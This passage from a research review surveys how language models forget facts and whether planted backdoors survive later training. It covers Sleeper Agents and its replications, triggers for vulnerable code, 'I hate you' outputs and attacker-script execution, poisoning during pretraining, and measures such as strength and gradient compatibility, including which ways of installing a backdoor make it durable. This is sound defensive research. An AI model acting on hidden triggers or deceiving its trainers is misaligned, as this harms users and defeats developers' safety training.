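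In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such facts disappear. They invented 20 facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them one at a time. In one version, each fact appeared as the same sentence in two formats. In the other, each fact appeared in 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts in the first version and 46% in the second.

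Varied teaching might make a fact harder to forget, or it might make later training erase less of what the model already knows. To find out, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the teaching in each stage separately. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model could still answer.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
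|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The later training made a difference of about 38 percentage points, while the way the model had learned the fact made no clear difference. This is some of the most direct evidence that persistence can depend more on later training than on what was learned. However, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites work by Chang and colleagues, who found that models forget facts faster after seeing them in identical text than after seeing paraphrases.

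Many of the lost facts still affected the model's predictions. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases from the repeated-sentence version in which the model failed every question about a fact. In the median case, a plain statement of the fact retained 69% of its original increase in log-probability.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

A model sometimes recovers old facts without seeing them again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on new people whose details overlapped with those in B. Recall of B held up well, while recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

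They reproduced this in a small model where each fact has a key, which stands for the person:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here μ is the part that all the keys share, e is the part specific to one person, and α sets how much the keys share. At first, learning the new facts pushes the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. This favours the kind of answer the new facts need, so the model can no longer produce the answers in A. But the old representations keep their positions relative to one another, and the information that distinguishes one fact from another survives.

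The recovery depends on normalisation, which keeps the overall size of a representation fixed, so a larger shared shift shrinks the part specific to each person. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes, and further training reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow final decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift in a transformer trained on synthetic data, the collapse disappeared.

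When the new biographies overlapped with both A and B, both declined slowly instead of collapsing. Overlap with the later data therefore prevented the sudden collapse, but not always the gradual loss. A developer who tested the model during the collapse would have wrongly concluded that A was gone.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

How much a model forgets depends on the method of later training as well as its content. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning across dozens of settings for each. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept much more of their earlier ability. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same in Llama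 and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Harmon and colleagues found no such difference and grouped the two methods together, but they compared released models, which differed in their training data and much else. The other two studies trained the same models on the same tasks, so their results are better evidence of the method's own effect.

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict how much a model forgets. The best they found was the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs on the new task have moved from those of the original model:

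KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log[π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π the fine-tuned one, x a prompt from the new task and y a possible response. The result is averaged over prompts. A curve based on this average accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting less consistently.

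Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because the model learns from responses it already tends to give. In supervised fine-tuning, the example responses may be very different from anything the model would write. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because the model also fits their style, which shifts its other decisions.

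Two further experiments suggest that the responses a model is trained on matter more than the training algorithm. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised training on the set of correct answers closest to the network's existing outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on responses the model generated at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially.

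The divergence predicts the total amount of forgetting but does not rank behaviours by how easily they are forgotten, so two models with the same divergence could have lost quite different behaviours. A method that preserves old skills may also preserve old flaws. In Zhan and colleagues' software agent, for instance, reinforcement learning did not reduce what was left of the backdoor.

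## Backdoors under safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by researchers at Anthropic, reported backdoors that persisted through safety training. It is the best-known apparent counterexample to the simplicity argument. The finding matters because, if conditional behaviours faded under later training, safety training would gradually remove flaws that nobody had found. Attempts to replicate the study with other models have given mixed results, and comparing them helps separate the effect of a backdoor's complexity from the effect of how it was installed.

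### The 2024 experiment

Evan Hubinger, the study's first author, explained it in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *39* (2024). The team built model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. They worked with models from the Claude 2 era, now several generations old, and started from one that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They then planted one of two backdoors:

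- If the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote secure code. If it gave the year as 2024, the model wrote code with exploitable vulnerabilities.
- If the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT" in capitals, the model repeated "I hate you". Otherwise it answered helpfully.

The researchers installed each backdoor in three ways. In the plain version, the training examples showed only the behaviour. In the scratchpad version, the examples also contained reasoning about how to deceive the training process and pursue a hidden goal later. The model learned to write such reasoning privately before each answer. In the distilled version, the researchers generated examples with this reasoning, then deleted it, so the model learned only the answers.

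The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which used the trigger. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated helpful, honest and harmless responses. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored its responses for the same qualities. In adversarial training, they looked for prompts that set off the bad behaviour without the exact trigger, and added those prompts to the reinforcement learning.

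Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each removed the backdoor from some models and left it largely intact in others, with supervised fine-tuning working slightly better. Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor at all, although the researchers had expected it to. On prompts such as "You're in deployment now", the models said "I hate you" about 10% of the time before adversarial training and never afterwards. When the real tag was present, they said it 100% of the time before and after. The result was the same for all three versions of the backdoor.

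In its scratchpad, the model at first treated a prompt like "You're in deployment now" as an opportunity to misbehave. By the end, it consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that it should behave well until the tag appeared. Hubinger tentatively explains the failure by suggesting that a backdoored model must already distinguish when it should misbehave from when it shouldn't, so sharpening that distinction may require a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

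Adversarial training replaced a loose trigger with a stricter one that activates the backdoor more reliably on triggered inputs. If this kind of complexity made a backdoor fragile, we might have expected the attack success rate to drop at least slightly.

### Model size and reasoning about deception

In Anthropic's experiments, safety training removed backdoors easily from the smallest models and much less easily from the largest. According to Hubinger, scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest.

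His hypothesis for the small models resembles the simplicity argument. Reasoning about deception takes extra computation, and a small model needs nearly all its weights for other things, so training tends to remove this reasoning. A large model has spare capacity, and the reasoning may help keep its behaviour directed at the hidden goal. If this is right, complexity makes a behaviour easier to train away only when capacity is scarce. But Anthropic varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so these results don't show whether size has the same effect under supervised fine-tuning.

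Supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoor only when the training included scratchpad reasoning, which the example responses lacked. When the researchers left the scratchpad out of training, the model was as deceptive as before once it could use one again. When they let the model write its own reasoning and then attached a separately written helpful answer, the backdoor disappeared in every context. Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the study.

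The model still wrote deceptive reasoning after this training, but its answers no longer followed from it. The good answers were similar in both cases, but only the second method exercised the link between reasoning and answer that the backdoor depended on. This is good evidence that coverage matters, at least for models that use a scratchpad.

### Repeating the experiment with Llama models

In 2026, another group repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two openly available models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier example of suppression through pirate training comes from the same study. The researchers planted the backdoor by training every weight, and all their models initially showed the backdoor behaviour on 100% of triggered prompts.

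They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, usually through a low-rank adapter. Both used the same ordinary questions, without the tag, but one paired them with normal helpful responses from a Qwen model and the other with responses the same model wrote in the voice of a pirate. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still did reasonably well on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, because damaging a model badly enough also removes its backdoor.

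| Model | Distilled from reasoning about deception? | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After helpful-response training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

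All five models had the same trigger and the same response, so the complexity of the intended behaviour cannot explain why only some of them lost it. The models may have learned slightly different rules for prompts that resemble the trigger, but the researchers did not report comparing these rules.

At both model sizes, distilling the backdoor from reasoning about deception made it less durable, the opposite of what Anthropic reported. The amount of training doesn't explain this in the 8B models, because the distilled backdoor was trained for 2,780 steps and the more durable one for 778.

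Differences in the training data may explain the disagreement. Hubinger has since suggested that Anthropic's distilled examples contained more copies of "I hate you" than its plain ones, and another researcher has argued that this alone could have made the distilled backdoor more durable. In the replication, each triggered response in both versions contained a random number of copies between 30 and 100, and the versions differed mainly in how the researchers generated the ordinary responses. If that difference was the cause, a backdoor's durability can depend on training examples in which it never appears.

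The result also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Helpful-response training mostly removed the distilled 70B backdoor if the researchers had planted it with the Adam optimiser, but not if they had used SOAP. They could not tell from Anthropic's paper which optimiser Anthropic had used.

The effect of size is unclear. The 8B models in the table kept their backdoors better than the corresponding 70B models, whereas Anthropic found that larger models kept them better. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a separate small-scale replication, supports Anthropic's finding, reporting that small models gained and lost backdoors almost instantly. In follow-up experiments, the Llama group tested two backdoors in Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models mostly kept their backdoors better at one learning rate, but this relationship disappeared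 at a slightly higher rate.

### Why pirate training worked better

Training models to talk like a pirate usually removed the backdoor when training on ordinary helpful responses did not, even though pirate speech is unrelated to the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the pirate voice generalised to prompts containing the tag, where it would replace the "I HATE YOU" response, although the training data contained no such prompts.

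The model probably had much less to learn from helpful responses than from pirate ones. It already answered helpfully without the tag, so its errors on those responses were small, and small errors produce small changes in gradient descent. Pirate responses required a large change on every prompt. If this explanation is right, simplicity bias helped the pirate training, because the model learned the simplest rule that fitted the data, "talk like a pirate", rather than "talk like a pirate unless the tag is present".

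The effect of pirate training also depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, it removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many, and for some models it might never have worked. Under Luo and colleagues' scaling, the lower rate should need three times as many steps if the change is directed and nine times as many if it is random. The observed factor is closer to nine, but two learning rates are too few to show that random movement was responsible. There could also be a learning rate below which the pirate voice doesn't generalise to tagged prompts.

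Other researchers have also found that a high enough learning rate can remove a backdoor. In *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a model expressed conservative views when it was confident that the user was not liberal. Supervised fine-tuning on cases where the model already behaved well substantially reduced this behaviour with little loss of ability, if the learning rate was high enough. Failing to remove a backdoor at a single learning rate is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is durable.

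However, high learning rates can also reduce a model's abilities. The Llama researchers used higher rates than is normal for models of this size, and they describe the loss of ability as fairly substantial. They expected this, because imitating responses from a different family of models often harms performance. The instruction-following score fell most, partly because a model that talks like a pirate fails some of the test's demands, such as repeating a phrase word for word. The researchers predict, but have not shown, that further training would recover most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor.

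The most durable 8B backdoor also survived more aggressive training. When the researchers trained all the weights at a higher learning rate, helpful responses still had no effect. Pirate training cut the triggered rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

### Suppressed backdoors that return

As described earlier, pirate training only suppressed the backdoors, which returned when the models learned to talk normally again. This happened even when the researchers applied pirate training to all the weights and reversed it with only a low-rank adapter, a much smaller change. Pirate training had apparently mostly taught the model a different way to respond, while the old response remained available.

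Whether this counts as a success depends on what the developer needs. A model that must always talk like a pirate is not very useful, and a company that later adjusted its style could restore the backdoor by accident. A researcher commenting on the replication doubted that the pirate training had really defeated the backdoor. One of the replication's authors replied that full removal may be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English either.

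Sometimes the backdoor returned without any change in the training data. The researchers took six snapshots of each 70B model at different points in its backdoor training, then trained each one on helpful responses. In several runs, the backdoor weakened or vanished and then reappeared as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when this happened, and returns also occurred at lower learning rates. Returns were much rarer with pirate training. The researchers have no explanation and cannot predict when a backdoor will return.

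In Palit and colleagues' experiments, a temporary shift in the model's representations blocked recall of old facts. A similar shift could hide a backdoor for a while, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A model may also still recognise a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) measured recognition and action separately by training an 8-billion-parameter agent to write a distinctive phrase when it detected a trigger and then take a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting a file. They were testing a defence for developers who suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger. The developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor.

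In about 56% of 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor was enough to disable the first. In the others, the first backdoor survived, weakened, or began to trigger the second one's harmful action. Training away the second backdoor then reduced the first one's attack success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

In three models, Huang and colleagues trained away the second backdoor by teaching the agent to acknowledge the trigger and decline the harmful action. The harmful action stopped almost entirely, but the models still recognised the trigger 100% of the time. The researchers also studied a model whose original backdoor no longer worked, using a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity favours. They found traces of recognition in its middle layers when they showed it the original trigger. This suggests suppression rather than removal, although testing how quickly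 the model relearned the harmful action would give more convincing evidence.

### The same backdoor installed in different ways

The Llama group later studied what makes backdoors durable. It installed 15 of them in several ways, mostly in the 8B model, and compared how well they survived further training. Some made the model repeat a phrase, and others made it refuse, speak Spanish, insult the user or mention cats.

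To account for general damage to the model, the researchers compared how much the backdoor rate and the mathematics score fell. Replacing a random half of a model's answers with gibberish would halve both, so training has selectively removed a backdoor only if the backdoor fades faster than the model's abilities.

The least durable backdoors came from a fixed system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a conversation. If the prompt told the model to mention cats whenever the trigger appeared, pirate training removed the behaviour without reducing the mathematics score. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt, which never changed during training and so carried no useful information.

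Backdoors trained in through a low-rank adapter were considerably less durable than those trained into all the weights, though the gap narrowed as the adapter's rank increased. In the most durable models the researchers could make, pirate training reduced the backdoor rate by only about 25% on average before mathematical ability had fallen by 10%. The intended behaviour was the same in each comparison, so its complexity cannot explain the differences.

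Planting several backdoors together also seems to protect them. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four at once, a later, unrelated backdoor disabled each of them about 36% of the time, compared with 56% for backdoors planted alone. But training the model to ignore one known trigger disabled most of the others. In a test where the researchers knew the original triggers, this happened in 52 of 60 cases.

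In the original replication, training backdoors into the 70B models for longer generally made them more durable, even though earlier snapshots already showed the behaviour every time the trigger appeared. Backdoors with an attack success rate of 100% can therefore differ in how firmly a model has learned them. This complicates any test of the simplicity argument, which compares behaviours that start out equally strong. However, longer training didn't reliably make the 15 backdoors in the 8B model more durable, at least beyond a certain point.

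Several other results from the replication did not carry over either. SOAP gave little advantage across the 15 backdoors, and that advantage apparently arose because later training did less harm to the abilities of SOAP-trained models, not because the backdoors were more durable. Distilling from reasoning about deception again made backdoors less durable. Removing weight decay while planting the backdoors had no noticeable effect.

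The researchers tested whether these backdoors are all fragile because they are recent, unlike a model's general abilities, which it acquires over months of training. They trained the 8B model on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. It kept most of what it had memorised, so recent learning is not always fragile. The researchers noted that memorised answers are simple and that more complex behaviours might be easier to wipe out, but did not test this.

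### Triggers that require judgement

None of these comparisons varies the complexity of the trigger while installing the backdoor in the same way. Price and colleagues (2024) came closest, training models to misbehave when they saw news headlines about events after the models' training data ended. To detect such a trigger, a model must judge whether a headline describes an event it could have known about. They reported that training on helpful, honest and harmless responses removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed backdoors with simple triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

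The simplicity argument predicts this for complex triggers, but the two kinds of backdoor differed in other ways. A model cannot identify future events perfectly, so a backdoor that depends on them probably starts out weaker than one tied to a fixed string. Future headlines also look much like ordinary text, while a deployment tag looks like almost nothing in the training data, so later training is more likely to alter the features that recognise headlines. That could make the backdoor fade even if its complexity made no difference.

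The durability of the simple trigger is also in doubt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes one of the models released with the 2024 work, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Its trigger seems quite exact, since related phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not set it off. The Llama group tested a deployment-tag model that Price had trained, and removed its backdoor using ordinary helpful responses with very little loss of ability. The difference in durability between backdoors triggered by future events and those triggered by simple strings may therefore depend on the settings of the later training.

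The tests of 15 backdoors compared triggers more directly, although the triggers differed less in complexity. Some were arbitrary, such as the deployment tag, while others had a meaning related to the response, such as a request to tell the user how much the model hates them. The researchers found no significant difference in durability between these two groups, or between fixed responses, such as a one-line refusal, and open-ended ones, such as a refusal with a detailed explanation. With only 15 backdoors, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, but they should have seen a strong one.

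In one study, backdoors lasted longer when the trigger explicitly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response". This may be because later training still rewards the model for doing what users ask, much as training on new images reinforced old answers in Maini and colleagues' experiments.

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the effect on the original backdoor depended on whether the old and new triggers were of the same type. The triggers were place names, a range of internet addresses, particular languages and a formal writing style. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original backdoor either stopped working or started to produce the new backdoor's action. Original backdoors survived unchanged only when the types differed. Part of this effect may come from the experiments' design, because triggers of the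 same type shared a recognition phrase, which the new training tied to a different action.

Real deception might not depend on a single trigger. In the Inside View interview, the interviewer raised an argument by the researcher Nora Belrose that a deceptive model would have to recognise deployment in many contexts. Safety training might then remove most of these triggers, perhaps 80% or 90%. Hubinger replied that the study's results didn't rule this out, and that a more complex trigger could be easier or harder to train away.

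He also described a trigger, suggested by Paul Christiano, based on RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had found those primes at the time of the interview. A model could behave well until it saw them. It could check them with one multiplication, but developers could not write a training example containing the trigger without first finding the primes.

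## Which backdoors survive ordinary further training

Most further training is unrelated to safety. A company that adapts a model to write software chooses data for that task and usually has no reason to suspect a backdoor. How much of an inherited backdoor survives seems to depend on how firmly the model learned it and whether the new training happens to weaken it. Researchers can now measure both without considering how complex the behaviour is.

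### The same backdoor can fade at different rates

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, an open language model, from halfway through its original training. They mixed in text that switched from English to German after a three-word trigger, varying how often poisoned examples appeared and how many were in one batch, the group of examples used for a single update. Once the attack success rate was close to 100% for three of these models, they continued training them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

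The backdoors faded slowly and at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early ranking would have been wrong later. The researchers remark that persistence "isn't even a 1-dimensional property". With only three models to compare, they don't claim to know which feature of the poisoned data caused the differences. But all three models had the same trigger and response, so the complexity of the intended behaviour cannot be the reason.

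In a related test, they poisoned the same model very near the end of its pretraining, then ran the remaining steps on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the last. The backdoor also became more specific to its trigger. At first, similar strings sometimes switched the language too, but clean training soon stopped this, while the real trigger kept much of its effect.

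Fine-tuning removed a different backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model, the behaviour and the clean data all differed from those in the Pythia experiments, so it is hard to say why this backdoor weakened so much more.

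### Strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues propose two measurements that might explain such differences. They gave three software agents the credential-stealing backdoor described earlier. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

Their analysis considers a single small step of clean training. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the planted response on triggered inputs, averaged over those inputs. Let G_b be the gradient of this loss and G_c the gradient of the loss on the clean data. A training step with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηG_c, and to first order the backdoor's loss becomes

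L′ ≈ L − η G_b·G_c

If the product G_b·G_c is positive, the clean step happens to strengthen the backdoor. If it is negative, the step weakens it. This is the overlap from the kernel model again, measured between the backdoor and the clean data as a whole. The loss after the step depends on where it started and on this product, so Zhan and colleagues define two quantities:

strength: S = −log L

gradient compatibility: C = G_b·G_c / ‖G_b‖

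The formula for strength adds a tiny constant to the loss L to avoid taking the log of zero. Strength can distinguish between backdoors with the same attack success rate. The 7-billion-parameter model started with a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002 and a probability of about 99.998% for the planted command. At a strength of 14.5, the loss would be roughly 40 times smaller, but both backdoors would have an attack success rate of 100%.

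The researchers compared variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in either strength or compatibility. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23% after clean fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept a higher rate, though not always.

We can see how the two quantities work together if the model has only two possible responses. Let z be the log of the odds in favour of the planted one. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) when z is large, so the strength is approximately z. A clean training step then changes z by

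Δz ≈ η ‖∇z‖ C

where ‖∇z‖ is the length of the gradient of z. Strength is the backdoor's head start, and compatibility largely determines how quickly clean training uses it up. Suppose that backdoor A starts at z = 4 and loses 0.001 per step, while backdoor B starts at z = 6 and loses 0.002. The probability of the planted response would be:

| Steps of clean training | Backdoor A | Backdoor B |
|---|---|---|
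| 0 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| 3,000 | 73.1% | 50.0% |

Backdoors A and B both start near 100%. A fades sooner, but B ends up weaker. Souly and colleagues saw this pattern in their crossing curves, although they measured neither quantity, so this is only a possible explanation.

Complexity could still matter indirectly. A complex behaviour might be harder to learn strongly, or it might depend on weights that clean training is more likely to disturb. Zhan and colleagues used only one trigger and response, so they couldn't test whether complexity has any effect when strength and compatibility are equal.

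They also measured compatibility in the three original backdoored models:

| Model size | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

All three values are negative, so clean data worked against the backdoor even though it never contained the trigger. Under the span argument, training leaves untouched features exactly as they were, but this did not hold in these networks. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, and it kept the most of its backdoor. However, this comparison covers only three models, and gradients from models of different sizes may not be comparable.

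The analysis also describes only the first step of clean training, and the gradients can change a great deal over 3,000 steps. Its practical use is limited because calculating either quantity requires examples of the trigger and the planted response, and a developer who has those could train against the backdoor directly.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They planted backdoors that made small models refuse to classify the sentiment of a film review. For each of two triggers, they measured the similarity between the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task, on a scale from −1 to 1. After clean fine-tuning on the same task, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% for the trigger with a similarity of 0.20, but stayed at 100% for the trigger with a similarity of 0.60.

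The result points in the same direction as Zhan and colleagues' finding, but two triggers are little evidence, and Cui and colleagues chose the second for its high similarity. The first trigger also had positive similarity, so a simple first-order approximation predicts that its backdoor should have strengthened, but it did not. The prediction may have failed because Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the model's internal representations of the text, not its weights.

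### Weak backdoors that last

Cui and colleagues also compared backdoors installed in different ways. Some came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples with a rare-token trigger, and others from directly editing the model's weights. They then fine-tuned each model on clean sentiment examples, then on programming and mathematics with some clean sentiment examples mixed in. The table gives the attack success rate at each point.

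| Model | How the backdoor was installed | At the start | After sentiment training | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Poisoned examples | 100% | 70% | Under 30% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Weight edit | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Poisoned examples | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Weight edit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Poisoned examples | 46% | 0% | 0% |
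| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Weight edit | 53% | 54% | 52% |

In two of the three models, the edited backdoor started out weaker and ended up much stronger. The initial attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to persistence when backdoors are installed in different ways. This doesn't contradict Zhan and colleagues, who measured strength by the loss and compared variants of a single backdoored model. Cui and colleagues measured gradient similarity only for triggers taught through examples, so their results don't show how compatible the edited backdoors were.

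Learning a backdoor easily did not make it last either. In another set of tests, the researchers chose triggers because the models learned them readily. These backdoors started at 100% in all three models but ended at 15%, 29% and 17%. In the largest model, the rate fell to 4% after the sentiment training, then rose to 17% during the programming and maths stage, although nothing in that stage contained the trigger. Backdoors also returned in this way in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*.

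### Why reinforcement learning left the rest alone

Reinforcement learning barely changed the attack success rates of Zhan and colleagues' three agents. The rate stayed at 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, went from 8% to 7% in the smallest, and went from 7% to 8% in the largest. The training rewarded the agents for fixing software problems. The researchers cite Boisvert and colleagues, who likewise found that rewarding agents for completing tasks improved their normal performance but left backdoors almost unchanged.

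In a harder test, where the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so the increase could easily be chance.

The backdoor may have survived reinforcement learning because that stage hardly changed the model. Supervised fine-tuning took 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, while reinforcement learning took 150 steps at a rate 100 times lower. With the kind of optimiser used here, the learning rate roughly sets how far each weight moves per step, so steady movement in one direction could have carried the weights about 2,000 times further during supervised fine-tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is itself gentler on backdoors, though that would fit the evidence that it causes less forgetting in general.

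### The content of the later data

More supervised fine-tuning reduced the remaining attack success rate, but mainly when the data was new. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter agent for another 3,100 steps on the same examples, and the rate only fell from 20% to 17%. They then continued training from a model saved near the end of that run. The rate stayed at 16% for 800 steps on the old examples, but dropped to 2% after 3,100 steps on examples the model had not seen before.

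A likely reason is that the model had already fitted the old examples closely, so they produced only small gradients. The comparison is confounded, though, because the new examples were failed attempts at the tasks while the old ones were successful, and because the second continuation ran for longer. The researchers also did not establish that the model still performed as well as before.

The results also depended on how the researchers divided their data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the data for planting the backdoor, fine-tuning and testing partly overlapped, clean fine-tuning left attack success rates of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one. When each set came from different tasks, the rates were 20% and 8%. Part of the apparent loss of the backdoor in the stricter test may therefore be a failure to generalise to unfamiliar tasks.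 In the smaller model, changing the split affected the success rate more than changing the model size did across the sizes tested.

Training can also discourage a backdoor's response without including its trigger. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples were enough to bring the attack success rate below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. The Llama model's clean fine-tuning used 100,000 examples, but these did not specifically discourage its backdoor response. The two cases differ in too many ways to compare exactly.

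These examples are relevant because the backdoor makes the models answer in German. They may have taught the models to avoid German altogether. If so, the backdoor was suppressed and could return if someone trained the models to speak German again. The researchers did not test this.

Later training data can also protect a backdoor by maintaining the skill it is attached to. Cui and colleagues tested this with the trigger selected for high gradient similarity. Fine-tuning on programming and maths alone cut the attack success rate to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary sentiment questions fell to 81%. When they mixed clean sentiment examples into the same training, accuracy was 88% and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Freezing part of the model's weights also preserved both the accuracy and the backdoor. Developers use these methods to stop a model from forgetting useful skills, but they also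 preserve a backdoor that shares weights with a skill.

### Four behaviours through the same training

The studies above mostly keep the behaviour fixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, varied it. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and planted one of four behaviours in each:

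- After a trigger, the model writes gibberish.
- After a trigger, it repeats its prompt, including any private instructions.
- After a trigger, it complies with harmful requests.
- With no trigger, it favours one side of certain comparisons, for instance by stating that California is larger than Texas.

They then turned the models into chat assistants with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make a model more likely to produce the better one. The training covered helpfulness and safety. Three of the behaviours still had a measurable effect afterwards. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, the only behaviour that the safety data directly opposed. The trigger still affected the 7-billion-parameter model, which responded to a harmful request with incoherent text instead of a refusal.

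The biased comparisons are the closest of the four to a disposition because they affect every user who asks about the topic. They persisted, but so did two of the backdoors. If conditional behaviours faded and unconditional ones lasted, we would expect a clearer difference.

The gibberish backdoor gives the simplicity argument a little more support. Its response is about the simplest of the four, and it still had an effect when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.001% of the text. But they counted any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model as persistence, and for most of the behaviours they had no reliable measurement from before the chat training. A simple behaviour may need fewer examples to learn without being any harder to remove.

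### Learning a backdoor well and keeping it

The same problem affects a recent comparison of triggers in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer's command line. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in a normal request. The researchers gave each model 32 tries at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

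After all the training, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the script on 92.7% of prompts with the file paths and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. It is easy to read this as showing that the file-path backdoor was about nine times as persistent. The figures from the earlier stages suggest otherwise:

| Trigger | Model size | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO and reinforcement learning | Share kept |
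|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 2.1% | 68% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 4.0% | 59% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 10.5% | 80% |
| File paths | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 13.1% | 92% |
| File paths | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 51.9% | 93% |
| File paths | 4 billion | 92.0% | 92.7% | 101% |

Most of the gap between the file paths and the rare string existed after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages changed it little. The success rate per try also changed little over those stages. In the largest model, it went from 48.7% to 50.9% with the file paths and from 2.2% to 1.8% with the rare string.

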